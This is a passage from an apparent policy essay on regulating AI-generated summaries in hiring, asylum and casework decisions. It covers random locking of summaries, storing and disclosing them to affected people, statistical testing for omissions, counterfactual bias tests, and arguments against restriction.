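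For a recruiter with 200 applicants, the rule would defeat the purpose of the tool, because reading every CV at four minutes each takes more than 13 hours. The employer could instead lock the summaries for 20 applicants chosen at random, whose CVs would take 80 minutes to read. The recruiter would judge those 20 from their CVs, then open the summaries and record any change of mind. This would give the employer a running estimate of how much the summaries affect decisions, but it would not protect the other 180 applicants.

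Software can require caseworkers to record a first judgement before they see the AI's output, but it can't make them think about the case first. A busy caseworker can type "undecided" and move on. Time stamps would show if someone spent only 40 seconds on 50 pages, and supervisors could check how often first judgements are blank or identical. But if supervisors used these records to punish people for changing their minds, caseworkers would learn to stick to their first answer.

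### Keeping and disclosing summaries

Rules could also require organisations to save every summary, record when the decision-maker opened it, and give a copy to the person affected. This would not stop a bad summary from influencing a decision, but it would show the summary to the person most likely to notice an omission, such as the asylum claimant who knows that she explained the dates.

Much of the legal basis already exists. Under the AI Act, organisations using high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months and tell people when AI assists in decisions about them, but neither duty applies to exempt summary tools. A summary of someone's file is personal data, so people can usually ask for a copy under the GDPR and its UK version. But they can't ask for a summary they don't know exists, so automatic disclosure would matter more than another right to request it.

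No experiment described here tests whether disclosing summaries leads people to correct errors in them. Many asylum claimants would need a translation or a lawyer's help, and some summaries contain confidential material about other people. Decision-makers would also receive more complaints, some about omissions that made no difference. The organisation should probably send the summary with a draft decision, when errors are still easy to correct, rather than waiting for an appeal.

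Enforcement would be fairly easy, because an auditor could take a random sample of decisions and check that each has either a stored summary or a record that nobody used one. The stored summaries would also let researchers study the effect of bad ones, which is very hard if the organisation has deleted them.

### Testing before use

A regulator or a buyer could refuse any tool whose developer has not tested it for omissions and slant. The framing-change rate would detect some shifts in tone, but a summary can omit a decisive fact without changing its sentiment. A better test would be to plant such facts in realistic files and count how many appear in the summaries.

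A test like this needs to be large to show that a problem is rare. If a tool drops a decisive fact from a share p of files, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent files is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a tool fails in 1% of files, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 files is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that the tool fails in fewer than one file in 100 therefore needs about 300 files without a failure. A tool that met this standard could still fail in up to 200 of 20,000 files a year.

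Developers can also change one detail of a file and see whether the summary changes in ways it should not. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman did this with the care records of 617 people in England, creating versions that differed only in the person's gender. Google's Gemma model described men's health needs more prominently than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council could have used this result to choose between the two models. A reader with only one version of each summary would have been unlikely to notice the bias.

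These tests examine only the text. Measuring how it affects people's decisions takes a randomised trial, usually with thousands of cases. A small employer cannot run one, but a national asylum agency or a vendor with hundreds of customers can. Regulators could require trials only for tools used on that scale and accept tests of the text for the rest.

The main practical difficulty is that language models change often. A result for one model may not hold for its replacement, and even a new prompt can change what a summary emphasises. The test files would have to stay secret, and the developer would have to repeat the test after each significant change. Text tests are cheap enough to repeat this often, but trials with people usually are not.

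### The case against restriction

People summarise selectively too. A junior doctor who presents a patient to a consultant decides what to mention, and so does a colleague who writes up an asylum interview. Few organisations test these accounts for omissions or save every version. Restricting AI summaries because they are selective would hold them to a standard that human summaries have never had to meet, and could lead people back to human summaries that are worse.

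AI summaries are also easier to examine than human ones. Rickman could produce thousands of summaries from the same records with only the gender changed. A social worker couldn't do the same, because they would notice the change and might remember the first version. If a test finds a slant, the developer can try to fix it for every user at once.

That uniformity is also the best reply to the argument. Colleagues who summarise badly usually do so in different ways, and people who work with them learn what each tends to miss. A model with a slight bias repeats it in every file, so an error that would be tolerable in one person's work can skew thousands of decisions in the same direction.

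Withholding reasons can also hide mistakes. Suppose a credit system confuses a loan applicant with someone of the same name. An officer who sees only "decline" has no reason to doubt it. If the system adds that the applicant missed three payments on a car loan, and the file shows no car loan, the officer can quickly catch the error. The AI's reasons also seemed to help people catch its errors on the law school questions.

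However, these examples involve recommendations. When the tool gives no recommendation, its reasons cannot expose a mistake in one. Having the summary makes it easier for the officer to find mistakes in it, but those mistakes would not mislead the officer if the summary were withheld.

Both arguments are strong against a general ban and against withholding reasons from people who can check them. They are much weaker against testing tools and keeping copies of their output, since neither takes anything away from the decision-maker. If human summaries are just as selective, organisations could keep those too and test a sample of them.
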